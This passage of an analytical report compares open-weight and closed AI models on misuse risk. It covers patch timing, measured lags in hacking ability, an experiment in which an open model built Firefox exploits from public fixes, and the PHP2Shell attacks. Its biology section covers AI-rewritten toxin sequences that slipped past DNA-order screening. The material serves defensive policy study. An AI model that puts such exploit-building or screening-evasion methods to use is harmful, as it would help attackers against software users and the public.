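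The drawback of approval in advance is that an organization may not discover it needs help until it is under attack. OpenMined proposes checking the request as well as the customer. Hugging Face could have sent its logs with technical proof that they came from its own systems and that its security team was analyzing them, and the developer could have made an exception for that one task. OpenMined is testing the technology and has an interest in promoting it. The idea would work better for logs than for a program like OpenWorker, because proving that you own the code doesn't prevent someone else from attacking it.

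Vetting also favors large, established organizations. A volunteer who maintains a small library may have no employer to register. A company in another country may not qualify, or may lose access without warning, as users of Mythos 5 did in June 2026. Axios adds that restricted models often cost more. Some defenders can't use any hosted model because they aren't allowed to send their code or logs to another company. Blanco considers this the most important difference for a head of security choosing between a downloadable model and a hosted one.

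Volunteers who maintain open-source software can benefit from a restricted model without having access to it. They receive findings from Anthropic's searches and Patch the Planet, and Z.ai has offered to scan their projects with a GLM model. These efforts only help public code that somebody else considers important, which excludes software outsiders can't see, such as a hospital's in-house scheduling system or a small water company's control software. Owners of such systems have the strongest claim to need open weights, provided they can find someone to run the model and act on the results.

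A defender of this kind has an advantage over an outside attacker because it knows more about the systems it protects. When the CyberGym researchers gave the same AI agent more information about a known flaw, its success rate at triggering the flaw rose from 3.45% to 17.12%. Blanco infers that an agent defending a company's systems can do better than the test scores suggest, because it can use the inventory of machines, the software versions and the results of earlier checks, all of which an attacker has to discover. The advantage is smaller for open-source code, which both sides can read in full.

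Defenders also don't seem to need the newest weights as soon as a developer finishes training them. Hugging Face managed with a model that was months behind, and Trail of Bits came second in DARPA's contest without the most advanced models. Axios notes that researchers without Mythos can already find many of the flaws it finds. The outside review of GLM-5.3 held back its weights for only about two weeks. A longer delay would probably have done little harm to the hospital and the water company, which could have kept using GLM-5.2. It would also have given the maintainers of those 269 projects more time to work through 2,383 flaws that the public didn't yet know about.

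## Whether defenders fix faster than attackers exploit

The strongest closed models usually appear some months before open-weight models of similar ability. Defenders with access to a closed model can use those months to find and repair flaws before attackers have an unguarded model that could find the same ones. Whether that is enough time depends on how long the repairs take.

### A timing model

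Suppose a new closed model can find a kind of flaw that earlier models missed. Defenders take F months to find one such flaw, X months to write and publish a fix, and I months to install it. An open-weight model with the same ability appears L months after the closed one, where L is the open-closed lag. Attackers can then exploit the flaw for E months:

E = max(0, F + X + I − L)

If finding a flaw takes 2 months, fixing it 3 and installing the fix 4, defenders need 9 months. If the open model is released 6 months after they start, the flaw is exposed for 3 months. If it is released after 10 months, defenders finish a month before the release and the flaw is not exposed. Saving a month at any stage helps as much as delaying the release by a month, so faster repair could in principle replace restrictions on release.

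In practice, installation is gradual. Suppose the fix comes out after 5 months and half of the remaining machines install it each month. When the open model arrives at month 6, half the machines are still vulnerable, and at month 9 about 6% are. The 4-month installation figure therefore depends on how many vulnerable machines society will tolerate.

The formula also assumes that attackers wait for the open model. Some can find flaws without AI or trick a closed model into helping, so exposure to them starts sooner. Those who do wait still need time to find the flaw and build an exploit, which has the same effect as a longer lag.

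### How far open models trail

In July 2026, AISI used two kinds of test to measure how far open models lag behind closed ones. It gave models five attempts at each of 70 short hacking tasks, which ranged from ones a data analyst could manage to ones that need an expert. It also had them attack simulated company networks, including one attack with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier on the short tasks, but in the 32-step attack it got only as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier.

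| Test | Open model | Lag behind closed models | Exposure if repairs take 9 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short hacking tasks (AISI) | GLM-5.2 | 4 months | 5 months |
| Short hacking tasks (AISI) | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 months | 4 months |
| Simulated network attack (AISI) | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months | Just over 2 months |
| Index of hacking ability (Epoch AI) | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months | 2 to 3 months |

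AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks. The networks also had no defenders trying to stop the attack. AISI had earlier measured a lag of 6 to 10 months in internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025. If repairs take 9 months, that earlier range leaves zero to 3 months of exposure, compared with 2 to 5 months for the newer range.

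The result in the last row, published in October 2026, comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists it alongside an estimate from May that open models trailed by an average of four months in general ability. The longer lag in hacking doesn't necessarily mean that open models were falling behind again, since AISI and Epoch AI used different tests. But closed models had made an unusually large jump in April 2026, with Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and AISI had warned that its July figures did not predict whether open models would match that jump.

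The lag can look much shorter on a single test. Axios reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on the CyberGym test, beating Anthropic's Fable 5. Fable 5 was already in public use in June, so by this measure the lag had almost disappeared. Z.ai had trained GLM-5.3 specifically for such work by letting it practice in controlled environments, which may have helped it more on CyberGym than it would in a real intrusion.

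Attackers who wait for open models to match closed ones also pay less. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI found that GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task, against $15.17 for Claude Opus 4.6. DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task, against $12.50 for Claude Opus 4.5. An attacker with a fixed budget could therefore make more than twice as many attempts with GLM-5.2 as with Opus 4.6, and more than forty times as many with DeepSeek V4-Pro as with Opus 4.5.

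Defenders can't know the lag in advance. A company that plans for seven months and gets four has three months of unexpected exposure, so it is safer to plan for the short end of the range.

### Z.ai's two-week delay

In the two weeks between announcing GLM-5.3 and releasing it, Z.ai tested and strengthened the safeguards while its security partners tried the model. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes that Z.ai then published the weights under the MIT license, which lets anyone use and modify them.

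In the timing model, two weeks add half a month to the lag and cut the exposure in the example from 3 months to 2.5. The benefit is smaller for software that the partners didn't examine. Even when the partners found a flaw immediately, the software's maintainers would rarely have had time to fix it and get the fix to users before the weights came out.

Two weeks is more useful for installing fixes that already exist. The announcement warned companies with overdue updates that a stronger hacking tool was about to become public, and most could install at least their urgent updates in that time. But Z.ai's delay was a small part of the defenders' head start, because Project Glasswing had begun on April 7, more than four and a half months before GLM-5.3's weights appeared.

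### From a published fix to an exploit

Attackers can sometimes learn about a flaw from its fix. A published fix shows which part of a program changed, and an attacker who works out why can attack machines that don't have the fix yet. The time between a fix's publication and its arrival on users' machines is called the patch gap. It is a particular problem for open-source projects such as the Firefox browser, whose developers add fixes to public code before they ship them to users.

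*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) tested whether an open-weight model could exploit this gap. The researchers, who work with Epoch AI, tried to imitate an unsophisticated hacker with limited resources. They used GLM-5.3 against each of the six Firefox versions released between September 17 and October 26, 2026, giving it only information that was public when that version came out. The model worked offline for up to 48 hours per version.

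GLM-5.3 built a working exploit for all six Firefox versions, the fastest in 12 hours. Each exploit would have given an attacker access to the files of anyone who visited a malicious web page. Computing cost about $1,000 per version, but the Firefox research cost more than $100,000 in total, including preliminary tests and work on the environment. The lower figure is a better guide to the cost of continuing. With a working setup, an attacker could target every weekly release for a year for about $52,000.

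Similar attacks on Google's Chrome browser failed, although the researchers spent about $100,000 on them too. They don't consider this strong evidence that Chrome is safe, since better instructions or a stronger open model might succeed. They also make no claim about whether open models favor attackers or defenders overall.

The attacks on the most recent Firefox versions relied on both the flaw revealed by a fix and a second, unpublished flaw. The researchers reported the unpublished flaw to Mozilla, which develops Firefox, and Mozilla repaired it in the version released on October 27. This should make similar attacks harder in the future. The open model also helped defenders in this case, because GLM-5.3's search for an exploit led to the repair.

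Anthropic had earlier run a similar test with Claude Mythos Preview, which built 8 working exploits from 18 Firefox fixes, or 44%. GLM-5.3 succeeded on six out of six, but the two tests defined success differently, so they don't show which model is better at building exploits. Even a 44% success rate could be enough for an attacker, because a new release can contain many fixes and the attacker needs only one of them to be useful. If each fix independently gave a 44% chance of an exploit, five fixes would give a 95% chance of at least one.

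Keeping source code secret only partly prevents attackers from turning fixes into attacks. Anthropic also gave Mythos Preview 21 fixes for the core of Windows, whose code is not public, and the model turned 8 into complete attacks. Ament and colleagues have not tried this with open-weight models but expect the threat to grow as those models improve.

The patch gap changes the timing model because an attacker who starts from a fix can use an open model that already exists. If building the exploit takes e months, the exposure after publication is I − e, regardless of the open-closed lag. In the earlier example, installation takes 4 months and an exploit takes two days, so the flaw is exposed for almost 4 months instead of 3. A longer head start would help only with flaws that defenders haven't yet published. Repairing thousands of flaws also opens thousands of patch gaps.

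Shorter release cycles give attackers less time to exploit a flaw after its fix becomes public. Suppose a fix enters the public code at a random point between releases, ships in the next release and installs immediately, while attackers need two days to build an exploit. If releases come every four weeks, users are exposed for an average of 12 days per fix. If they come weekly, as they now do for Firefox and Chrome, the average falls to 1.8 days. If attackers need only 12 hours, the average with weekly releases is 3 days.

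Ament and colleagues also recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship and moving them from test versions to users faster. But fewer outsiders can check a private fix, and a shorter test period gives users less time to notice if the fix breaks something.

### PHP2Shell

The PHP flaw that Calif found with GPT-5.6 Sol became the best-known security problem of October 2026. Researchers named it and a related flaw PHP2Shell. Under the right conditions, either could let an attacker run code on a web server without logging in. CBS News' *What to know about the PHP bug* (2026) reported that 70% of the world's websites were affected.

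The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) recounts that a PHP developer noticed signs of the problem in 2024 while repairing something else that an outside audit had found. The security team suspected that an attack might be possible but couldn't find a way to carry one out. It considered several repairs, but each would have broken existing programs, made servers easier to crash or required changes to many extensions written by other people. The team made decisions by consensus and couldn't agree, so the work stalled and restarted for months, a delay the foundation calls "a structural failure".

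On August 11, 2026, Calif demonstrated an attack and OpenAI independently reported the same underlying cause. The repair then became the foundation's top priority. AI therefore contributed proof that the flaw was dangerous enough to justify an imperfect fix, rather than the original discovery. The foundation had PHP scanned with Claude Mythos earlier in the year, but it credits the reports from Calif, OpenAI and Wiz with making the full impact clear.

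The PHP developers planned to publish the fixes on October 22. Two days before, someone leaked the flaws' identification numbers and the planned date, but not how the flaws worked, according to The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell* (2026). The developers then moved the release up to October 21.

Even the original date would have been too late, because attackers first tried to exploit the flaws on October 17. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reported those attempts, and mass activity soon after the fixes appeared. By October 17, defenders had known about a working attack for 67 days, and they took 71 to publish a fix. These dates are consistent with OpenAI's statement, relayed in *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026), that advanced AI had found the flaws before attackers did, but the fix still came after exploitation had begun.

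Many servers could not install the fixes, because the PHP project repairs only its four most recent version lines. The security company Mallory counted about 1.5 million internet-facing machines that reported their PHP version, and The Hacker News notes that 59% of them reported one too old to receive fixes. Some of these machines may be safe, because companies that package PHP sometimes repair old versions themselves, and the count doesn't establish that every old version was vulnerable. But an unsupported server that nobody replaces never gets the fix, so no realistic delay by attackers would eliminate its exposure.

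GreyNoise, a security company that watches for attacks with its own sensors on the internet, recorded 209,276 attempts to exploit the flaws between October 21 and 28 (*PHP2SHELL Activity 2026*, 2026). It confirmed only two successes on its vulnerable sensors, both from the same address on the last day. Most attempts evidently failed, but these figures don't show how many other servers attackers got into. *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) reported that hackers linked to China had compromised 24 firewalls, pursued targets in four countries, and breached a network connected to the US government.

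### What AI did for the attackers

AI's part in the attacks on PHP is less well documented than its part in the defense. The first attempts came three days before the leak, so those attackers either found the flaws themselves or learned of them from someone who already knew. They could have done either without AI. GreyNoise's counts don't distinguish exploits written by people from those written by models.

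The leak gave other attackers a reason to look for the flaw, and recent experience suggests that a hint can be enough to find one. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a programmer whose AI agents found an unpublished flaw from only a rough idea of what it was about. GreyNoise detected a scan for PHP2Shell less than 18 hours after the leak and about five hours before the official details appeared. A scan looks for possible targets and doesn't prove that the sender had a working exploit.

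Old flaws had been protected because few skilled people looked for them, and that was also changing for PHP as a whole. *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw* (Arghire, 2026) reports that someone published another serious flaw two days after the PHP2Shell fixes, and that PHP took almost four weeks to announce the updates expected to repair it. During those weeks the flaw was public and had no fix, so attackers didn't need to work backward from one.

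### The cost of hurrying

Speed makes mistakes more likely. *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reported that on November 19 PHP released fixes for another seven critical flaws, one of them left over from an incomplete repair of PHP2Shell. Operators who had updated promptly in October had to update again. The October work was not necessarily careless, since the flaws were in parts of PHP that almost every request uses, and the developers had struggled for two years to find a repair without serious side effects.

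Hurried updates can also stop systems from working. Between November 11 and 17, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency, among others. The Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* that the government and the companies had no evidence of a cyberattack or a common cause. But the US director of national intelligence attributed one outage, the National Security Agency's, to the rush to repair flaws that AI had found. Microsoft said its own outage did not stem from AI.

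Companies usually test an update before installing it widely, but the delay becomes riskier when attackers build exploits faster. In a hypothetical example, suppose an untested update has a 2% chance of causing an outage that costs $500,000, an expected loss of $10,000, and a week of testing removes that risk. If attackers need a month to build an exploit, the week of testing adds no security risk, and the company would be right to test first. If they need one day, and each of the other six days brings a 0.1% chance of a break-in that costs $5 million, the expected loss from waiting is $30,000, and the company would be right to install the update immediately.

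A hospital whose equipment fails after a bad update may lose much more than $500,000, so it can't simply adopt the faster schedule. It needs updates that are easy to reverse, or a way to shield the vulnerable system while it tests, and neither depends on which AI model the attackers use.

### Lambert's "fine"

In early October, before the PHP disclosures, Nathan Lambert argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally published the weights of Claude Mythos in April. Lambert expected that a leak would have led to more security incidents, but by speeding up existing trends. Lambert's evidence was that the month after the release of GLM-5.3, which Lambert judged to have reached Mythos's level of ability, had been quiet. The predictions of disaster were testable, and Lambert thought they were likely to be wrong.

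In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) returned to the question on October 30, after what some were calling "Black October". Lambert largely stood by the argument, though nervously, and acknowledged not being a security expert. Lambert no longer thought "fine" was the right word for an expensive, forced change in how the industry maintains software, and gave more credit to those who had predicted instability rather than catastrophe. The disruption had so far mostly affected organizations that run large digital services, which Lambert considered a good sign that might not last.

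The Firefox experiment did not change Lambert's mind, because an exploit is only one step in an attack. The attacker still has to set up a malicious page, get people to visit it and profit from the stolen files. Reports that security teams were overworked also seemed to Lambert like a sign that the system was working, since more people were repairing the flaws.

The original argument wrongly treats a release in August as a test of a release in April. In the timing model, publishing Mythos as soon as it was ready would have reduced the lag to zero and raised the exposure from 3 months to 9. A quiet September shows at most that the world could cope with such a model after defenders had spent several months preparing. GLM-5.3 may also have been weaker than Mythos. If Epoch AI's lag of six to seven months is counted back from GLM-5.3's release, the model matched the best closed models of early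 2026, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

Lambert could answer that defenders had not achieved much by then. Even in November, maintainers had fixed only 12% of the open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. If most of the flaws remained when GLM-5.3 came out, attackers in September faced much the same software as they would have in April, which makes the lack of a disaster stronger evidence for Lambert's view. How much stronger depends on what Glasswing's members had fixed in their own products, which the 12% figure doesn't include.

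### Attackers whom nobody watches

In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, the security researcher Joshua Saxe worries less about the strongest model than about one that attackers can run in private. Saxe describes a criminal economy in which some groups sell access to hacked networks, others move the money and others sell tools. Saxe thinks most of these groups aren't held back by any single task, so a model that helps with many tasks could change their work more than one that is exceptionally good at finding flaws. A hacker could supervise a team of AI agents as they broke into a network, kept their access and spread to other machines.

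This challenges Lambert's reassurance that an exploit is only one step, because the same model can help with the other steps. It also falls partly outside the timing model, because even perfect patching would not keep out an intruder who enters with a stolen password. Defenders would need other target-side measures, such as stronger login checks and monitoring of their own networks.

Saxe points out that Anthropic has already documented work of this kind, in reports on criminal hacking and on a spying campaign that AI largely carried out. In both cases the attackers used Anthropic's hosted models, so the company could examine the activity and close the accounts, but nobody could do this if a group ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines.

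The protection this monitoring provides depends on whether the company running the model acts on what it sees. Ament and colleagues paid for access to GLM-5.3 through several providers, including Z.ai, and encountered no refusals or safeguards from any of them. They had described their work as a security exercise, but say it otherwise looked like a real attack. An attacker could therefore have used those hosted services almost as easily as a private copy, at least until somebody investigated and asked for the records.

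The same difference in visibility distorts the record of attacks. OpenAI could tell Hugging Face whose models had broken into its systems, but no developer could do that for a criminal group's private copy of GLM-5.3. Investigators would have to seize the group's machines or find traces of the model in what the attack left behind. A count of publicly attributed attacks will therefore include a larger share of the attacks that used hosted models than of those that used open ones, so a low count for open models is weaker evidence of safety than it appears.

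## Defenses against biological misuse

Engineered disease is a hard test for the claim that target-side defenses can make up for the loss of central correction, because nobody can patch a human body against a disease the way they can patch a server against a security flaw. If an attacker has a capable model without safeguards, defenders have to keep the attacker from getting the necessary materials or limit the resulting outbreak.

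| Defense | Speed against a new threat | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Screening of DNA orders | Immediate if the software recognizes the threat; otherwise it needs an upgrade | Customers of suppliers that screen |
| Disease surveillance | Days to weeks after the first infections | Places that test patients or sewage |
| Vaccines and treatments | About 11 months for the first Covid-19 vaccines, and longer to reach most people | Usually one disease at a time |
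| Respirators and clean air | Immediate where the equipment is already in place | Most airborne diseases, known or unknown |

Screening can prevent an attack. The other defenses reduce the harm once people are already infected.

### Checking orders for dangerous DNA

Biologists who need a particular piece of DNA usually order it online. They send a company the sequence of nucleotides, the chemical letters of DNA, and the company makes the molecule and ships it. IFP's *How to secure the DNA supply chain*, a June 2026 strategy, argues that almost every way to engineer a pathogen that could cause a pandemic relies on synthetic DNA or RNA. Someone who learns a laboratory procedure from a language model still has to get the DNA from another source.

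Suppliers that screen orders compare each one with a database of known sequences. According to *Beyond sequence similarity*, the software flags an order if its closest match is a "sequence of concern", such as part of a dangerous virus, and otherwise clears it. Suppliers may also check who the customer is. The need for both checks became clear in 2006, when a commercial supplier sold a fragment of smallpox DNA without adequately vetting the buyer, as Mehta and Hopkins (2026) recount in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*. The main suppliers later formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members follow common screening rules.

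### The repair of the screening software

Matching an order against known sequences catches a dangerous sequence only if it resembles one in the database. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and two quite different chains can fold into a similar shape and do the same job. AI design tools can therefore rewrite a toxin's sequence while trying to preserve its function. Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* (2025) compares this to paraphrasing a sentence.

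In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Science, October 2025), Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues tested whether such rewriting could get past screening. They used open-source design tools to rewrite 72 legally controlled proteins into more than 70,000 sequences, then ran these through the software that suppliers use. They did not make any of the proteins. One screening tool flagged only about 23% of the rewritten toxins, according to eWeek's *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens*.

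Most of the companies that make the tools then upgraded them, and average detection rose to 72%. This isn't a strict before-and-after comparison, because the earlier figure is for one tool and the 72% is an average. Many of the rewritten proteins probably wouldn't work. The team's preprint, *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, reports that the upgraded tools caught an average of 97% of those that computer predictions rated most likely to work.

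This was a target-side defense. Central correction was impossible because nobody could recall the design tools, so the researchers repaired the software that screens designs before suppliers make the physical molecules. The upgrade was easier to distribute than a fix for Log4j or a language model, because many suppliers get their screening from a few specialist companies. But it did nothing about suppliers that don't screen.

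The repair came from a small team working in secret, not from the open scrutiny that Raymond described. According to Microsoft, the team began in fall 2023, borrowed its procedure from the emergency response teams that handle software flaws, and shared details only with people who needed them. The public learned of the problem in December 2024, when the team posted its preprint after the upgrades. The team kept the secret for more than a year partly because few people had both the skill and the reason to look for the flaw.

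### How long the repair will last

Splitting a sequence into short pieces gives screening software less to recognize. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026) tested the upgraded tools on fragments 25 to 200 nucleotides long, taken from 5,505 sequences, most of them rewritten by AI. Two of the four tools remained reliable down to about 50 nucleotides. Of the other two, one missed too many dangerous fragments and one flagged too many harmless ones, though newer versions of both did better.

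The test somewhat favored the screening tools, because the researchers chose rewritten sequences that at least three of the four had already caught at full length. The tools also performed worse as the fragments became less like anything in nature. Current design tools seem unable to produce working proteins that are that unusual, and laboratory tests with harmless proteins support this conclusion. If better design tools can produce them, Wittmann and colleagues expect today's screening software to become ineffective. Its replacement would have to predict what a sequence does, and no such system is ready for use.

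Design tools are improving quickly. *ADAPT*, a proposal for a program to detect AI-enabled threats, cites an April 2025 US National Academies report that concluded AI tools could not design a virus from scratch. In September 2025, researchers published the first working genomes generated entirely by AI, for a virus that infects bacteria. Existing software could still detect them because they closely resembled natural ones. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis*, which describes a free screening service, predicts that screening will prevent widespread access to pandemic agents for perhaps many years, though protein design will gradually make it less effective.

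### Who screens, and who has to

More than 700 companies in 81 countries supply synthetic DNA or RNA, according to a copy of an industry map on Longterm Wiki. The largest, including BGI and Tsingke Biotech in China, which has no national screening policy, generally screen orders. Mehta and Hopkins note that smaller suppliers screened less consistently as of 2024.

*New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, describes a policy the White House issued on November 5, 2026. Anyone who receives federal money for life-science research will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen every order of 50 nucleotides or more with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified, check their customers and report flagged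 orders. Violators can lose their funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years. The policy also requires new benchtop synthesizers, machines that make DNA inside a laboratory, to block any job that verified software hasn't approved.

The rules take full effect in October 2027, and they don't apply to privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. Two bills in Congress would extend screening to the whole American market. American DNA manufacturers and the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter supporting such a law (FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026)).

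Several biosecurity experts welcomed the policy but pointed out gaps, as Wang (2026) reports in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* ("US issues new rules on synthetic DNA"). Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology worries about orders below the 50-nucleotide limit. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University notes that the policy does not cover machines already in laboratories, and that people can alter organisms without ordering DNA. NIST has received no guaranteed funding for the extra work.

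Elsewhere, most rules are voluntary or unfinished. Britain published voluntary guidance in 2024. The European Union is considering a law with fines of up to 5% of a company's worldwide revenue, but Mehta and Hopkins don't expect it to be adopted before 2027. A bill in New Zealand has stalled over its provisions on genetically modified organisms. American rules may also affect foreign suppliers, because those that want federally funded customers will have to comply.

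### Coverage below 100%

IFP argues that screening can be effective even if only about 80% of suppliers do it, provided that attackers can't tell which ones don't. If attackers can tell, a single supplier that doesn't screen could be enough to make the others' screening ineffective.

Suppose 80% of suppliers screen orders and their software catches a dangerous order 90% of the time. An attacker who picks a supplier at random has a 28% chance of getting the order filled and a 72% chance of being caught and perhaps reported to the police. In the earlier example with 5,000 operators and five expected attacks a year, screening would reduce the expected number to 1.4 and leave a 75% chance of at least one. The risk of arrest would deter some attackers, lowering both figures. But an attacker who learns which suppliers don't screen can avoid that risk entirely.

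Certification makes it harder to keep secret which suppliers screen. Federally funded researchers have to know which suppliers are certified, and anyone with that information can see which are not. Some uncertified suppliers may screen anyway, so an attacker still can't be sure, but the uncertainty is greatest when every supplier has the same duty.

### What novices achieved with AI

The number of attacks these defenses must withstand depends partly on how many people a model enables to attempt one. Language models outperform experts on some written biology tests, but laboratory work also takes manual skill and judgment. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) provides the best public evidence on whether AI helps beginners with that work.

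The trial included 153 people with little laboratory experience. Of these, 77 were randomly chosen to have access to leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, while the other 76 had only the internet. For eight weeks in summer 2025, the participants worked without instruction on tasks that represent steps in building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus that isn't known to cause disease. The models ran without the separate filters that normally block dangerous biology questions, so the trial is more relevant to open models than a test of public chatbots would be.

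Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, so the models made no significant difference. More people with AI succeeded at growing cells (68.8% compared with 55.3%), but this could have been chance. People with AI also tended to get further through the procedures before they failed. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

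The models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and beginners were poorly equipped to notice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Participants who used a model more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells, and 40% of those with AI never uploaded a picture for it to examine. More practiced users might have gotten more help.

The result is weaker evidence of safety than "no significant difference" suggests. The researchers had expected about 19% of the internet group to finish the core tasks, but so few did that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The trial also tested models that are now more than a year old, so a new one could find a larger effect. If open models trail closed ones by four to ten months, the best open models had probably caught up with those in the trial by mid-2026.

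In other ways, the trial was easier than a real attack would be. Participants had an equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, and they did the steps as separate tasks. An attacker would first have to obtain the materials, which screening is meant to prevent. But an attacker might also pay to have some of the manual work done. The biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio is therefore starting a program on contract research companies and automated laboratories (Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*).

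### After the first infections

Surveillance detects outbreaks by testing patients, travelers or sewage. If infections double every three days, a warning one week earlier means about one-fifth as many people are infected when the response begins. That makes every later measure easier, but a warning protects people only if somebody can act on it. *Deterrence by Resilience*, a Harvard report (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), therefore treats detection, response and resilience as parts of one system, and uses Covid-19 to examine where monitoring failed.

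Vaccines are the closest biological equivalent to patching vulnerable software. Chinese scientists published the genome of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, and companies designed vaccines within weeks. American regulators authorized the first one that December. Testing, manufacturing and authorization took most of the time in between, and countries had reported about 1.8 million deaths by the end of the year. AI can also help design treatments. *Protein design, generative AI and biological security* notes that researchers have already designed proteins that bind to influenza and Covid-19 viruses. But designing the Covid vaccines was already fast compared with the later steps, much as finding software flaws is now faster than getting maintainers to fix them.

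Respirators and clean air can work before anyone identifies the disease. Suppose each infected person would normally infect three others. An outbreak shrinks if that number falls below one, so the defenses have to prevent more than two-thirds of infections. If 80% of people wear respirators that cut their risk by 80%, each infected person infects 3 × (1 − 0.64) = 1.08 others, and the outbreak still grows slowly. If filters or ultraviolet lamps also halve the remaining transmission, the number falls to 0.54 and the outbreak dies out.

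The figures are invented, but they show an advantage these measures have over screening. Protection adds up, so one person without a respirator doesn't cancel everyone else's. But the equipment has to be ready beforehand. Hospitals ran short of respirators in early 2020, and installing better ventilation across a country would take years. People also have to eat, sleep and care for the sick, often in homes that have neither filters nor lamps. These measures also do little against a toxin in food or an insect-borne disease.

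### Preparing before capabilities spread

Since these defenses take so long to build, several writers argue for starting before dangerous capabilities become common. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), Bernardi and colleagues define adaptation as reducing the harm from a capability that has spread to a given extent. They argue that adaptation is needed because restricting a capability becomes harder as more developers acquire it and also blocks its good uses. They divide adaptation into measures that avoid harmful use, defend against it or remedy its effects. For biology, these could be checking customers, cleaning the air and providing medical treatment, respectively. They present adaptation as a complement to restrictions on AI, not a replacement.

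In the 2025 essay *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse*, Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, doubts that governments can restrict an AI capability to a few actors for long, because the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls quickly. Toner calls the period between a capability's first appearance in a leading model and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer", and urges governments to use it to strengthen defenses before the capability spreads.

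Biological defenses started only when a closed model first shows a dangerous capability probably won't be ready before open models catch up. The measured lags between closed and open models range from about four to ten months, though most of those measurements concern hacking or general ability. The American screening policy needs about eleven months to take full effect, and the White House issued it fifteen months after its own deadline. The first Covid vaccines also took about eleven months. Leaving dangerous biology out of an open model's training data could lengthen the lag, but work on ventilation and worldwide screening rules would still have to be well under way before a closed model first showed the capability.

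In *My Techno-Optimism* (2023), Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argued for "defensive acceleration", which means favoring and speeding up technologies that make people easier to protect and harder to attack. Examples include air filtration, early detection of disease and better vaccines. Buterin prefers these to central control of AI partly because they don't require anyone to hold power over everyone else. *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (2026), published in Issues in Science and Technology, makes a similar argument, calling for at least as much attention to AI's uses in defense as to its dangers.

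Some technologies are hard to sort this way. For example, the ability to design a protein that blocks a virus overlaps with the ability to redesign a toxin. Air filters don't have this problem, but clean air is a public good, so Varian's theory predicts that private buyers will provide too little of it. Governments would have to pay for much of this defense or require it.

### Whether more investment favors defense

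Advances in AI act somewhat like extra investment by both attackers and defenders. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) modeled land invasions and cyberattacks and found that growing investment by both sides favors the attacker at first and the defender later.

A simplified version of the cyberattack model shows why. Suppose a system has ten weaknesses and each side independently finds each one with probability p. The attacker succeeds by finding at least one that the defender missed, which has probability 1 − (1 − p(1 − p))¹⁰. If p is 10%, the attacker succeeds 61% of the time. At 50%, the attacker succeeds 94% of the time, because the attacker finds many weaknesses and the defender still misses half. The success rate falls back to 61% when p is 90%, and to about 10% when p is 99%.

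The later advantage depends on defenders finding nearly every weakness and closing it permanently. Screening could come close, because it has a limited number of suppliers and machines to cover. Vaccines are less promising, because each new pathogen can create a weakness that earlier vaccines don't close. Clean air protects against many pathogens at once, so investment in it is more likely to reach the level at which defenders gain the advantage. In biology, though, defenders can know about a weakness for decades without being able to remove it. More intelligence on both sides helps defenders much less when the remaining work is to refit buildings and vaccinate billions of people.

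### What would be enough

Screening would be enough by itself only if nearly every DNA supplier and synthesis machine in the world used it, including for short sequences, and if the software could recognize dangerous functions in proteins unlike any found in nature. Attackers would also have to lack practical alternatives to synthetic DNA, and Gronvall argues that they already have some.

If an attack got through, surveillance would have to detect it within weeks, and respirators and clean air would have to keep the average case from causing more than one new infection until a vaccine was available. This would have to work in poor countries as well as rich ones, because an attacker can choose where to start. Even then, the first people infected would have no protection. That might be tolerable for a contagious disease, since these defenses could still prevent later infections, but a poison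 may harm no one beyond its first victims, which would leave the defenses nothing to prevent.

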